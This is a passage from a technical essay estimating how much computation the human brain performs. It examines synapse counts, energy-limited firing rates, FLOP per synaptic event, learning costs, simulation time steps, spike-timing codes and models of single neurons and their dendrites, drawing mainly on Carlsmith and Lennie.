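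Carlsmith's lower figure of 10^14 synapses is probably too low for the whole brain, since the cortex alone seems to have more. His upper figure of 10^15, which Markram also uses, is harder to rule out. Even so, the number of synapses is the best known of the three factors.

The number of synapses per neuron is a more common source of error. Lennie's figures imply 17,500 synapses for the average cortical neuron, well above the 1,000 to 10,000 that Carlsmith gives for the whole brain. The two are compatible because the cerebellum's many small cells bring the average down. Multiplying the cortical figure by all 86 billion neurons would give 1.5×10^15 synapses, which is probably several times too many.

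Electron microscope images can show where synapses are, but they show little about the receptors and other molecules that determine each synapse's strength. This doesn't affect the count, but emulating a particular brain would also require knowing the strengths.

### How often neurons fire

Merkle and Freitas assumed that a neuron fires 10 times a second on average, and Bostrom assumed 100. Individual neurons can fire that fast. Cells in a monkey's cortex briefly reach 100 spikes a second while the animal performs a task, and researchers have recorded bursts of over 400 a second in slices of human cortex. But the formula requires an average over all neurons at all times, including inactive ones.

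Electrode recordings tend to overstate this average. Experimenters usually find a neuron by moving an electrode through the tissue until it picks up spikes, so they may miss cells that rarely fire. *Neuron firing rates in humans*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, estimates that about 90 percent of neurons are silent in this way and concludes that many recorded rates are about ten times too high. Dividing the usual recorded averages of 3 to 18 Hz by ten gives 0.3 to 1.8 Hz. The bias may be larger in some parts of the brain. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin examined recordings of human neurons that respond to one person or object, and cite estimates that unreported silent cells could outnumber the reported ones thirtyfold.

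Lennie avoided the problem by calculating how many spikes the brain's energy supply can support. From measurements of glucose use, he calculated that the human cortex consumes 3.4×10^21 molecules of ATP, which supplies cells with energy, every minute. About half of this powers the pumps in the cells' membranes. Of that half, 1.3×10^21 molecules maintain the resting voltage of neurons and glia, which leaves 3.9×10^20 for restoring the balance after spikes. Each spike uses about 2.2×10^9 molecules in this way, more than half of them at the synapses it reaches. Dividing the available ATP by the amount used per spike, and then by the cortex's 19 billion neurons, gives 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, or about one every six seconds.

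The firing rates assumed in older estimates would require much more energy. If cortical neurons averaged 1.8 Hz, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 Hz it would use more than the whole body. At the 100 Hz Bostrom assumed, the cortex would need 79 times its normal energy supply.

The exact figure of 0.16 Hz is much less secure, because Lennie obtained the energy for spikes by subtracting one large, uncertain number from another. A modest error in either of them makes a big difference to what is left. In his supplementary analysis he varied the assumptions one at a time, and in the main paper he also combined several that favour a high rate:

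| Assumption | Average rate in the cortex |
|---|---|
| Lennie's best estimates | 0.16 Hz |
| Pumps use 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50% | 0.02 Hz |
| Pumps use 60% | 0.30 Hz |
| Glucose use is 50% higher, the top of the published range | 0.51 Hz |
| Several assumptions favour a high rate at once | 0.94 Hz |

Lennie concluded that no single source of error has a large effect, yet the results of changing one assumption vary about 25-fold. The average firing rate still stays below 1 Hz in every case.

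Later measurements raise Lennie's estimated firing rate only slightly, to a little over 0.2 Hz. He relied on an energy budget that used experiments on squid to estimate the energy needed to send a spike along an axon. In 2009, researchers found that axons in the rat hippocampus were about three times as efficient, according to Scientific American's *Earlier Model of Human Brain's Energy Usage Underestimated Its Efficiency*. The increase is small because sending the spike accounts for only about 40 percent of Lennie's total energy per spike.

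The average firing rate may also differ outside the cortex. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared rodents and primates and found that a neuron in the cortex uses at least ten times as much energy as one in the cerebellum. AI Impacts extended Lennie's result to the whole brain and got about 0.29 Hz. But for counting synaptic events, the best average would weight each neuron by its number of synapses. The cerebellum's many small cells would then count for much less than their share of all neurons, so a rate for the cortex may be a better guide than an average over all neurons.

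Hard thinking doesn't raise the average much either. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports an analysis in which a brain performing active tasks used only 5 percent more energy than one at rest. Even if all the extra energy went into spikes in the cortex, Lennie's rate would only about double.

Carlsmith uses firing rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz and gives most weight to the energy argument, although the experts he interviewed tended to use 1 to 10 Hz. Combining Lennie's rate with his synapse count gives about 5×10^13 synaptic events a second in the cortex, or 3×10^14 under his most generous assumptions. Carlsmith's high case has 10^15 events a second, which is probably more than the brain can power. The synapse count and firing rate in that case also limit each other, because a neuron with more synapses uses more energy per spike and so can fire less often.

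### How much arithmetic one event needs

The simplest way to model a synaptic event is to add the synaptic weight to a running total for the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. No multiplication is needed because a spike either arrives or it doesn't. Artificial neural networks do multiply each input by a weight before adding it, which takes two FLOP, but their inputs are more like firing rates than single spikes. A real neuron takes several spikes to signal a rate, so the comparison suggests fewer than two FLOP per spike.

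A computer can also do this addition at low precision. A synapse with 2^*n* distinguishable strengths can store *n* bits. Bartol and colleagues (2015), whom Carlsmith cites, estimated at least 4.7 bits per synapse, or about 26 strengths. They counted two strengths as different if an ideal observer could correctly tell, 69 percent of the time, which side of a threshold a signal was on, so a stricter test would have given fewer strengths. Other estimates range from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, and some experiments suggest that certain synapses have only two strengths. The neuron's voltage seems to carry 6 or 7 bits.

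Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, and a standard FLOP uses 32 bits, so the precision of synapses is no reason to raise the number of operations. A synapse with 26 possible strengths needs one addition per spike, the same as a synapse with two.

Real synapses are also unreliable. The chance that a spike releases neurotransmitter at a given release site can be below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and Lennie assumed that half of all arriving spikes fail. A model could imitate this by drawing a random number for each event, which Christiano expected to take little compute. Most neural network models leave out this randomness. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist, considered it an open question whether the brain adjusts the randomness in more complicated ways.

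A stronger reason to count more FLOP per spike is that the receiving cell's response takes time. Channels in the cell open and close over milliseconds, so its conductance, the ease with which charged atoms flow in, rises and then fades. A single addition replaces that changing flow with an instant jump. The difference can matter when two spikes arrive a few milliseconds apart, because whether they together make the neuron fire depends on how long the first one's effect lasts. Sarpeshkar, the bioengineer who also estimated the retina's computing needs, allowed 40 FLOP per spike to calculate this response over 20 milliseconds.

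Experts disagree about how much of this detail a model needs. Adam Marblestone, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, said that ignoring the shape of the response over time would give the wrong output. But he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought it likely that a model could summarise the changing conductance fairly easily or omit it. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for anything else Carlsmith might have missed, but no experiment supports 100 in particular.

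Sarpeshkar's full calculation, from 2010, still depends heavily on the firing rate. He allowed one FLOP for multiplying by the synapse's weight, 40 for the conductance and at least 10 for learning, or about 50 per synaptic event. With 240 trillion synapses and an average rate of 5 Hz, this gives 6×10^16 FLOP/s, which he presented as a lower bound. But Lennie's energy budget rules out an average of 5 Hz in the cortex. At 0.16 Hz, the same calculation gives 2×10^15 FLOP/s, about 30 times less, so Sarpeshkar's figure is not a reliable lower bound.

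### What learning adds

So far the weights have been fixed, but real synapses change with experience. A model that can do everything a brain can must be able to learn new tasks as it runs, which takes extra arithmetic.

Some changes to synapses are too rare to matter for the total. Many synapses sit on small bumps called dendritic spines, and in adult mice about 3 to 5 percent of these disappear and are replaced over two weeks. If human synapses turn over at the same rate, about ten million such changes happen in the cortex each second. Synaptic events there are millions of times more frequent, so each change could take thousands of FLOP without adding noticeably to the total.

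Changes in the strength of existing synapses could require more computation. Neuroscientists often model them with Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the cells on both sides of it, sometimes together with a signal such as reward. Each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Zador expected these rules to be broadly correct.

AI developers mostly train networks by gradient descent. The program measures the error in the network's output, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The backward pass takes about as much computation as running the network forwards, so learning roughly doubles the total. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does anything similar, but Pearlmutter and two other experts Carlsmith consulted, Konrad Kording and Blake Richards, favoured estimates in this range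 for the brain's learning. More elaborate methods, which also track how the slope of the error changes, would take vastly more computation in a network the size of a brain. Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses them, and Marblestone knew of no proposal for how it could.

The computation needed could also rise if a model must store more than one number per synapse. A synapse that changes easily soon loses old memories, while one that resists change has trouble forming new ones. In 2016, Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed that each synapse contains several interacting variables, some fast and some slow, which let it form new memories and keep old ones. Carlsmith estimates, with great uncertainty, that modeling these variables would take 2 to 30 times the computation of a model with one number per synapse. The low end has some support, because researchers who added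 30 such variables per synapse to an AI system in 2018 increased its running time by only 1.5 to 2 times.

Carlsmith also used energy to estimate an upper limit on the computation needed for learning. From Lennie's figures, he calculated that ordinary signalling takes more than half of the cortex's energy, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation is proportional to energy use, including learning should then less than double the total. However, he seems to have counted one item twice. He lists 13 percent for reversing the flows of charged atoms after spikes and another 13 percent for the spikes themselves, but in Lennie's paper these are the same use of energy. If that item is counted once, signalling takes about 41 percent, and learning could multiply the total by up to 2.4.

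That correction is small, and the argument it corrects is weak because a process that uses little energy can still take a lot of arithmetic to model. Researchers also don't know how much energy learning uses. In the model in *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information*, changing the synapses takes anywhere from a ten-thousandth of the neuron's electrical energy to a substantial share of it, depending mainly on how noisy the synapses are.

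Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for learning, the same range he uses for transmission. Including learning at most doubles his totals, which hardly matters in a range of four orders of magnitude. Kording suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which considerably outnumber its synapses, so learning could require more computation than that range allows.

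The count leaves out signals that don't pass through synapses in the usual way, but Carlsmith doubts that they add much to the computation. Some chemicals that neurons release into the surrounding tissue drift hundreds of micrometres and persist for minutes. A slow signal that reaches many cells at once probably takes less arithmetic to model than trillions of separate messages every second.

### Why the same method gives such different answers

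Freitas and Bostrom both multiplied neurons by synapses and firing rate, two years apart, and their results differ by a factor of 160,000:

| Step | Freitas, 1996 | Bostrom, 1998 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^10 | 10^11 | 10 |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Firing rate | 10 Hz | 100 Hz | 10 |
| Bits per signal | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Bits per operation | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| Operations per second | 1.6×10^12 | 2.5×10^17 | 160,000 |

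The first three rows are about the brain and account for a factor of 500. The other two are about how to convert signals into operations, which is not a question of neuroscience. They account for a factor of 320, or close to half of the gap when measured in orders of magnitude.

Neither conversion is convincing. Freitas treated 64 one-bit signals as a single operation on a 64-bit number, but each signal needs its own addition, and a 64-bit processor working at 8-bit precision can do at most eight of these additions at once. Bostrom counted every bit as an operation, although one addition handles all five bits of a signal. At one FLOP per synaptic event, Freitas's estimate would have been 10^14 FLOP/s and Bostrom's 5×10^16 FLOP/s.

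Freitas's estimate of 10^14 events a second looks reasonable by today's figures because two errors offset each other. He assumes only 10^13 synapses, at least ten times too few, and a firing rate about 60 times Lennie's. Bostrom's count of 5×10^14 synapses is plausible, and his result is high mainly because his firing rate is. At Lennie's rate of 0.16 Hz, he would have had 8×10^13 events a second, close to Freitas's estimate.

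Other estimates also agree closely despite different assumptions. Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 Hz and got 10^16 operations per second. Kurzweil, in 1999, assumed a tenth as many synapses but 200 calculations a second at each, and got 2×10^16. The engineer Carver Mead (1990) also reported 10^16, but he assumed 10^16 synapses and ten pulses a second, which should have given him 10^17. The agreement among these three results is weak evidence that they are right, because their synapse counts differ by a factor of 100 and Mead's result is within a factor of two of the others only because of the multiplication error.

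Better measurements would bring such estimates closer together, but they would still be weak evidence for one another because, as Carlsmith notes, they differ mainly in the numbers used and hardly at all in their basic assumptions. All of them are based on the assumption that the brain's useful work consists of small, roughly equal steps, one for each synaptic event. The estimates could all be too low if dendrites do a lot of computing of their own before a neuron fires, or too high if the brain is as wasteful as Meister suspects. Counting synapses and spikes more accurately cannot reveal either error. That would take a different kind of evidence, such as a test of whether models this simple can reproduce what real neurons do.

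## Spike timing and the size of the time step

Counting synaptic events assumes that a synapse needs no arithmetic until a spike reaches it, but many simulations divide time into short steps and recalculate every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of 1 millisecond and an average firing rate of 1 Hz, such a program updates each synapse about 1,000 times for every spike that arrives. Carlsmith puts the total for the whole brain at 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and each update may take several FLOP. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which some neuron models use, multiply the number of updates by ten.

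| What the program computes | Updates per second, 10^14 synapses | Updates per second, 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events at 0.1 Hz | 10^13 | 10^14 |
| Synaptic events at 1 Hz | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Every synapse, every 1 ms | 10^17 | 10^18 |
| Every synapse, every 0.1 ms | 10^18 | 10^19 |

An event-driven simulation computes only when a spike occurs or arrives, while a clock-driven one updates everything at every time step. Sandberg and Bostrom based their estimates on time steps, as did Markram, which helps explain why their figures are so high. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons may even be too low by their own method. Carlsmith points out that updating 10^15 components 1,000 times a second, at 10 FLOP per update, would take 10^19 FLOP/s.

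Carlsmith regards the extra updates as an engineering problem that has little to do with how the brain performs tasks. He accepts that his estimates could rise by a few orders of magnitude if he is wrong.

### Neurons by the clock, synapses by event

A program can also treat neurons and synapses differently. Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and Dharmendra Modha of IBM did this in C2, a simulator of the cortex. C2 updates each neuron at every step of, say, 1 millisecond. When a neuron fires, C2 creates an event for each synapse the spike will reach, and it does no work on a synapse without an event (Ananthanarayanan, Modha and colleagues, 2009). Modha (2007) announced in *Supercomputing 2007* that C2 could run a network on the scale of a rat's cortex in close to real time.

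Brette, Rudolph and colleagues (2007), in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, give a formula for the cost of this kind of program:

(neurons ÷ time step) × cost of a neuron update + synaptic events per second × cost of an event

For 10^11 neurons, the first term is 10^14 updates per second with 1-millisecond steps and 10^15 with 0.1-millisecond steps. The second term is the 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second counted earlier, and it does not depend on the length of the step. Simulating the brain in finer steps therefore takes far less computation than the table suggests.

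Updating neurons can nevertheless take more computation than processing synaptic events. If a neuron has 10,000 synapses and each receives one spike a second, an average of one spike arrives in every 0.1-millisecond step. Updating the neuron usually takes more work than adding that spike's synaptic weight. In Carlsmith's low case, with 1,000 synapses per neuron and a firing rate of 0.1 Hz, neuron updates outnumber synaptic events by 100 to 1. The total then depends mainly on how much arithmetic each neuron update takes.

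A spike's effect on the receiving cell lasts for milliseconds, which might seem to require updating the synapse until the effect has faded. Brette and colleagues explain why this is often unnecessary. Suppose each spike raises the conductance *g* of synapse *i* by its weight *w*, after which the conductance decays with a time constant τ:

dg_i/dt = −g_i/τ

If all of a neuron's synapses share the same τ, their total conductance *G* obeys the same equation:

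dG/dt = −G/τ

The program can therefore replace the 10,000 variables with one, *G*, adding *w* to it when a spike arrives and letting it decay. The method also works for more complicated responses if they are linear, meaning that the effects of separate spikes add up. It could remove most of the 40 FLOP per spike that Sarpeshkar allowed for this response, because the program would calculate the decay once per neuron instead of once per spike.

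Some synapses don't meet that condition. A synapse may saturate, so that a second spike has less effect than the first. NMDA receptors, which are common in the cortex, respond differently depending on the receiving cell's voltage. Such synapses may need their own updates between spikes.

Making the neurons event-driven as well would save little computation. Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007) note in *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations* that a neuron with 10,000 inputs, each firing at 1 Hz, has to process a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average. Lennie's figures for the cortex, 17,500 synapses per neuron and a firing rate of 0.16 Hz, imply about 2,800 incoming spikes a second. Updating the neuron at each spike would therefore take more updates than a 1-millisecond time step (1,000 a second) but fewer than a 0.1-millisecond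 step (10,000 a second).

Event-driven programs also have to keep upcoming spikes in order and revise their predictions whenever a new spike arrives. They need a formula that gives the neuron's state at any moment, and no such formula exists for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the classic description of how ion channels produce a spike. According to the documentation for Brian, a simulator of spiking neurons, event-driven methods usually take substantially more computation, especially in large networks.

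How much time a simulator saves by skipping idle synapses depends heavily on the firing rate. Natschläger (2003), in *Event driven simulation*, reported that his simulator ran only two to three times faster when it skipped them. But his neurons fired at about 30 Hz, and the program kept each synapse active for about 15 milliseconds after a spike, so a typical synapse was active nearly half the time. At 1 Hz it would be active 1.5 percent of the time, and the saving could be much larger.

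### Firing rates or precise times

How short the time steps must be depends partly on how the brain uses spikes, which neuroscientists have disputed for decades. If it uses a rate code, the information is in how many spikes a neuron sends over some period, or how many a group of neurons sends together. If it uses a timing code, the exact timing of the spikes matters too, usually relative to the spikes of other neurons.

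Some circuits clearly depend on timing. A barn owl locates sounds partly by how much earlier they reach one ear than the other. The ears are a few centimetres apart, so the difference is always well under a millisecond, and a simulation that rounded every spike to the nearest millisecond would lose most of it. Salamanders' eyes also use precisely timed spikes to signal visual patterns.

The evidence from the cortex is more mixed. When experimenters repeat a stimulus, a cortical neuron usually varies in how many spikes it fires and when it fires them. If this variation is noise, an average over many spikes or neurons would carry information more reliably than exact spike times. Spike rates have also worked well in engineering. In a 2012 study, people with paralysis controlled a robotic arm through implanted electrodes, using software that counted spikes over periods of 20 or 100 milliseconds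 and ignored their timing within each period.

Another argument for rates comes from adding or changing a single spike. When Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman did this in a large simulation in 2007, the whole network's pattern of firing changed within half a second. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers in living rats. They found that one extra spike led to about 28 more in the neurons it reached.

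Random events in cells constantly add, remove or delay spikes, so amplification on this scale should soon disrupt any precise pattern. Neurons might overcome the noise by firing together in strong volleys, but London and colleagues found that the events this would require were very rare. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates.

Other recordings suggest that coordinated volleys may be more common. *Neural synchrony in cortical networks*, a 2022 review, describes measurements in which a neuron's voltage changed little for a while and then made large, brief jumps, as it would if many inputs arrived together. An influential model that supports rate coding had predicted small, steady fluctuations.

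Rodents can detect a rapid train of spikes that experimenters evoke in one cortical neuron, according to *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations*. This behavioural evidence shows that a single neuron can affect behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether spike timing matters, because a rapid train changes both the neuron's firing rate and the timing of its spikes.

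Romain Brette, first author of the review of simulation methods, argues in *Philosophy of the Spike* (Brette, 2015) that variable responses are not evidence that neurons signal through their firing rates, because the variation may reflect differences in brain state that the experimenter didn't observe. An animal may be more attentive on one trial than on the next, or may remember the previous stimulus. In the visual cortex, researchers could predict much of a neuron's variation from the activity of its neighbours, so that part was not noise specific to the neuron. When researchers injected the same fluctuating current several times into a neuron in a slice of brain tissue, it fired at nearly the same millisecond each time.

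Brette also objects to treating chaos as randomness. In a chaotic system, small differences grow until long-range prediction fails, but short sequences can still be orderly. Meteorologists can't forecast the weather a month ahead, yet a rapid fall in air pressure is often followed by rain. Similarly, neurons could coordinate their spikes over tens of milliseconds even if nobody could predict when the pattern would occur. Two neurons might even be coordinated so precisely that exactly one of them fires each time, but to an experimenter recording from only one, its responses would look random.

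Brette thinks the important question is whether firing rates are enough to predict what the next neuron does. Two inputs that fire together may trigger a spike, while the same inputs firing slightly apart at the same rates would not. He thinks the burden of proof lies with those who want to replace spikes with rates. Mathematicians have managed this mainly for networks with sparse, random connections or a lot of independent noise, he notes, but real cortical networks have clusters and strong local connections.

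*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky et al., 2015) supports Brette's point about unobserved states. The researchers recorded from neurons in mice while tracking the animals' whisker movements as they explored objects. More than 70 percent of the spikes occurred within brief, millisecond-scale periods after a whisker touched something. The number of spikes per touch also varied less than it would if spiking were random, and often as little as is mathematically possible. If the experiment had not tracked the whiskers, the neurons might have looked noisy even though they were responding reliably to the animal's own movements.

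These results come from the same region of cortex in which London and colleagues found so much amplification, but the two findings may be compatible. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) simulated a piece of rat cortex in which the random release of neurotransmitter soon made the activity chaotic. Even weak signals from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses, could briefly overcome the chaos and produce reliable spike times. The cortex might therefore use precise timing when a stimulus arrives and depend more on firing rates at other times.

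Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are sufficient in many contexts but not all. Even if they were sufficient everywhere, modeling the brain might not take less computation. A program that gave each neuron a rate and sent it through every synapse ten times a second would make 10^15 to 10^16 updates per second, ten times the number of synaptic events if neurons fire at an average of 1 Hz. Most cortical neurons also fire too rarely to convey a changing rate on their own. A rate model saves computation mainly if each unit can represent a group of neurons.

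### Why precise timing need not mean short steps

The precision of the brain's code is how far a spike can shift in time before it makes a difference. A program can preserve that precision without shortening its time steps by storing the time of each spike as a number. Recording a spike's time to the nearest microsecond within a 1-millisecond step takes only about ten extra bits, since 2^10 is roughly 1,000.

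Morrison and colleagues built a simulator on this principle. It advances every neuron in fixed steps, but when a neuron crosses its threshold, the program fits a curve to the voltage to estimate when the crossing occurred. Halving the step cuts the timing error about sixteenfold with the best of their curves, but only by half in a conventional simulation that moves each spike to the end of its step. They tested the methods on a network of 12,800 neurons and concluded that theirs was faster whenever the error had to be below 0.023 milliseconds.

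A simulation may also need short steps only because of the method it uses to solve its equations. Suppose a current decays with a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, as it does in Morrison and colleagues' model. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve such equations, multiplies the current at each step by 1 − (step ÷ time constant). With a step of 1 millisecond that factor is −9, so a current that should vanish grows ninefold and changes sign at every step. The exact solution multiplies the current by e^−10, or about 0.00005, over the same step, and it works with a step of any length.

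The Hodgkin-Huxley equations have no such exact solution, and their variables change very quickly during a spike. Izhikevich's estimate of the computation they require assumes steps of 0.1 milliseconds. But a neuron spends most of its time between spikes. In 2005, William Lytton and Michael Hines described a program that gives each neuron its own time step and shortens it only as the voltage nears the threshold.

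Numerical errors can matter more when synapses learn from the order of spikes. Under one common rule, an input that arrives just before the neuron fires grows stronger, and one that arrives just after grows weaker. If a program moves both inputs to the end of the same step, it may strengthen the wrong one. Brette and colleagues simulated a neuron with 1,000 such synapses for 1,000 seconds. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, its average firing rate was about 10 percent higher than in an exact event-driven calculation, and the two rates approached each other only with steps 100 times shorter.

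Updating all the brain's synapses at steps that short would take 10^20 to 10^21 updates a second. The event-driven program got the exact answer without those updates, so the finding is not evidence that the brain needs that much computation. The finding also covers only one neuron and one learning rule, and a brain that tolerates unreliable synapses might well tolerate a 10 percent error.

Shorter time steps can't make a simulated network match a real one spike for spike. Morrison and colleagues observe that in a chaotic network, adding the same numbers in a different order causes rounding errors that soon lead to completely different spikes. So a simulation of a brain can at best produce the same kinds of activity and behaviour as the real one.

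How often a program must produce a result depends on the task. A robotic arm may need new instructions every 20 to 100 milliseconds, however precisely the spikes that control it are timed. A program that only has to match the brain's task performance can also use fine time steps only for the few signals that need them. To locate a sound from its arrival times, for example, it could sample two microphones every 10 microseconds and compare the recordings at 50 possible delays, which takes about 10^7 FLOP/s. Updating every synapse in a human brain every 10 microseconds would take 10^19 to 10^20 updates a second.

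## How much computation one neuron performs

A neuron fires or stays silent depending on the signals at its synapses. Pearlmutter told Carlsmith he expected the computation needed to determine which it does to be "in the noise", because there are so many more synapses than neurons. But a simulator may update each neuron far more often than each synapse, so the amount of computation depends on how detailed the neuron model has to be.

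### Four models of a neuron

The simplest model of a neuron is the threshold unit common in AI. It adds up its inputs and produces an output only if the sum is high enough. The threshold step takes about one FLOP. The unit has no spikes and no memory of earlier inputs.

Integrate-and-fire models also track how a neuron's voltage changes over time. Each input raises or lowers the voltage, which then leaks back towards its resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. Izhikevich's version adds a second variable for the cell's slower recovery, which lets it imitate neurons that fire in bursts or fire less often under a steady input. Simulating one neuron this way takes about 13 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time.

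Both of these models use a rule to produce a spike. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations instead calculate how channels in the membrane open and close, which produces the spike. They take about 120 FLOP to simulate 0.1 milliseconds of a neuron's activity. The usual single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron is still a point neuron, with one voltage for the whole cell.

A multi-compartment model divides a neuron into hundreds of short segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and calculates the current between neighbouring segments. It includes the dendrites but leaves out most of the cell's chemistry.

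| Model | What it keeps | What it drops | FLOP/s for one neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit, every 10 ms | Whether the summed input is high enough | Spikes, memory of past inputs, shape | 10^2 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | Voltage, spikes, patterns of firing | Separate channels, shape | 1.3×10^4 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | The channels that produce a spike | Shape | 1.2×10^6 | 10^17 |
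| Detailed multi-compartment | Shape, local channels and voltages | Most molecules | perhaps 10^13 | perhaps 10^24 |

The figures for the detailed model are very loose and may be hundreds or thousands of times too high.

### How well simple models predict spikes

Researchers often test neuron models by injecting a fluctuating current into a cell in a slice of brain tissue and giving the same current to the model. They count only the spikes that the cell repeats each time they inject the same current, since no model could predict the others. In results Carlsmith collected, simple models of the integrate-and-fire kind predicted 60 to 82 percent of these spikes in pyramidal cells, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex. For one class of inhibitory cell, the range was 60 to 100 percent. In a living animal, a threshold model predicted 90.5 percent of the spiking of a neuron that relays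 signals from the eye to the cortex.

These are good results for models that take so little arithmetic, but most of the experiments injected current into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites. When a 2014 study also injected current into a large dendrite, a model with just two compartments scored 72 percent, after allowing for the cell's own variability, compared with 76 percent for the best models of cells that received current only in the body. Real input arrives at thousands of synapses, which experimenters cannot all record at once, so simple models have had few tests under the conditions in which dendrites might matter most.

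Simple models have also worked for some small circuits whose function is known. About 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produce rhythms that control muscles, and single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models reproduce these rhythms. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit and found that very different cells and synapses could produce much the same rhythm. In locusts, one neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions seems to use the physics of its dendrites to take logarithms, add and multiply. A program doing the same job could perform those few operations directly, without simulating the dendrites.

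Stephen Larson warned Carlsmith against generalising from such successes, since scientists may have explained these circuits first because they are simple. Eve Marder, an expert on the crab circuit, said that most models of it do not reproduce its smooth changes from one mode of activity to another.

### What dendrites could add

Dendrites carry signals to the cell body, but they can also produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies. The position of a synapse also matters because NMDA receptors pass little current until the voltage around them has risen. Neighbouring synapses that are active together can therefore set off a large local response, called an NMDA spike, while the same synapses scattered across the cell might have little effect. A point neuron model cannot represent this difference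 because it leaves out the positions of synapses.

Dario Amodei, who was then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of dendrites limits how much this can cost. Inputs combine on a branch, and the results from several branches combine closer to the cell body. A tree can't have more of these combining points than it has inputs. Carlsmith illustrated the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. He allowed 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinear step, meaning one whose output is not simply proportional to its input:

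Point neuron: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

Neuron with ten subunits: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

Each of the ten subunits adds 100 inputs and applies a nonlinear step, and the cell body then does the same with the ten results. The dendrites raise the total only 11 percent above that of the point neuron. If every input had its own subunit, the total would be 12,010 FLOP, about 12 times the point neuron's.

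The argument is weaker if synapses need no computation between spikes. If each of the 1,000 inputs carries one spike a second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond, so each millisecond a point neuron needs 1 FLOP for the addition and 10 for its nonlinear step. Ten dendritic subunits that also update every millisecond raise the total from 11 FLOP to 121, and 100 subunits raise it to 1,111. Dendrites then multiply the computation by about 10 or 100, because their nonlinear steps still run every millisecond while few synaptic additions remain.

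A program could avoid much of this work by updating a subunit only when a spike reaches it, though subunits with active NMDA receptors would still need updates between spikes. Spikes can also travel back from the cell body into the dendrites, which complicates the argument's assumption of one-way flow.

The estimate therefore depends on how many subunits a real neuron has. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, report that models of human cells near the surface of the cortex can produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in rats. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, which proposed this measure, describes it as a lower bound on the number of subunits, because there could be nearly as many subunits as branches if the spikes came at different times. In Carlsmith's example, 25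 subunits would take 286 FLOP per millisecond. For 10^11 neurons, that is about 3×10^16 FLOP/s, roughly midway on a logarithmic scale between Izhikevich's model and Hodgkin-Huxley.

### A seven-layer network for one cell

A well-known study suggests a much higher figure. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to predict its output. They used a detailed multi-compartment model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5, one of the deeper layers of a rat's cortex, with 12 kinds of ion channel in each dendritic compartment. They put one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each of 639 segments and stimulated these 1,278 inputs with random spikes. The network received the same spikes and had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell fired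 in each millisecond.

In the first test, a network with a single hidden unit was enough to model an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. For the cortical cell, a thorough search found no fully connected network that fit well. A good fit took a temporally convolutional network, which applies the same filters at successive moments, with seven layers of 128 channels each.

This network explained 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. Its spike predictions had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.9911. The AUC is the probability that the network assigns a higher chance of a spike to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

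A network can have a high AUC and still make many errors, because spikes are rare. A neuron that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. If a network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2 percent of those silent milliseconds, it would produce two false spikes for every real one.

Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. When the researchers removed them and left only excitatory receptors that do not depend on voltage, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units reached an AUC of 0.9913. The single-unit network that had matched the integrate-and-fire neuron still failed, so the cell's other features also added some complexity. But NMDA receptors did not make every part of a neuron hard to predict. Four hidden units were enough for a single branch with nine NMDA synapses, taken from a model of a mouse neuron.

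Carlsmith worked out how much arithmetic the seven-layer network needs, and Beniaguev told him the result looked about right. Each channel covers 35 milliseconds of its input:

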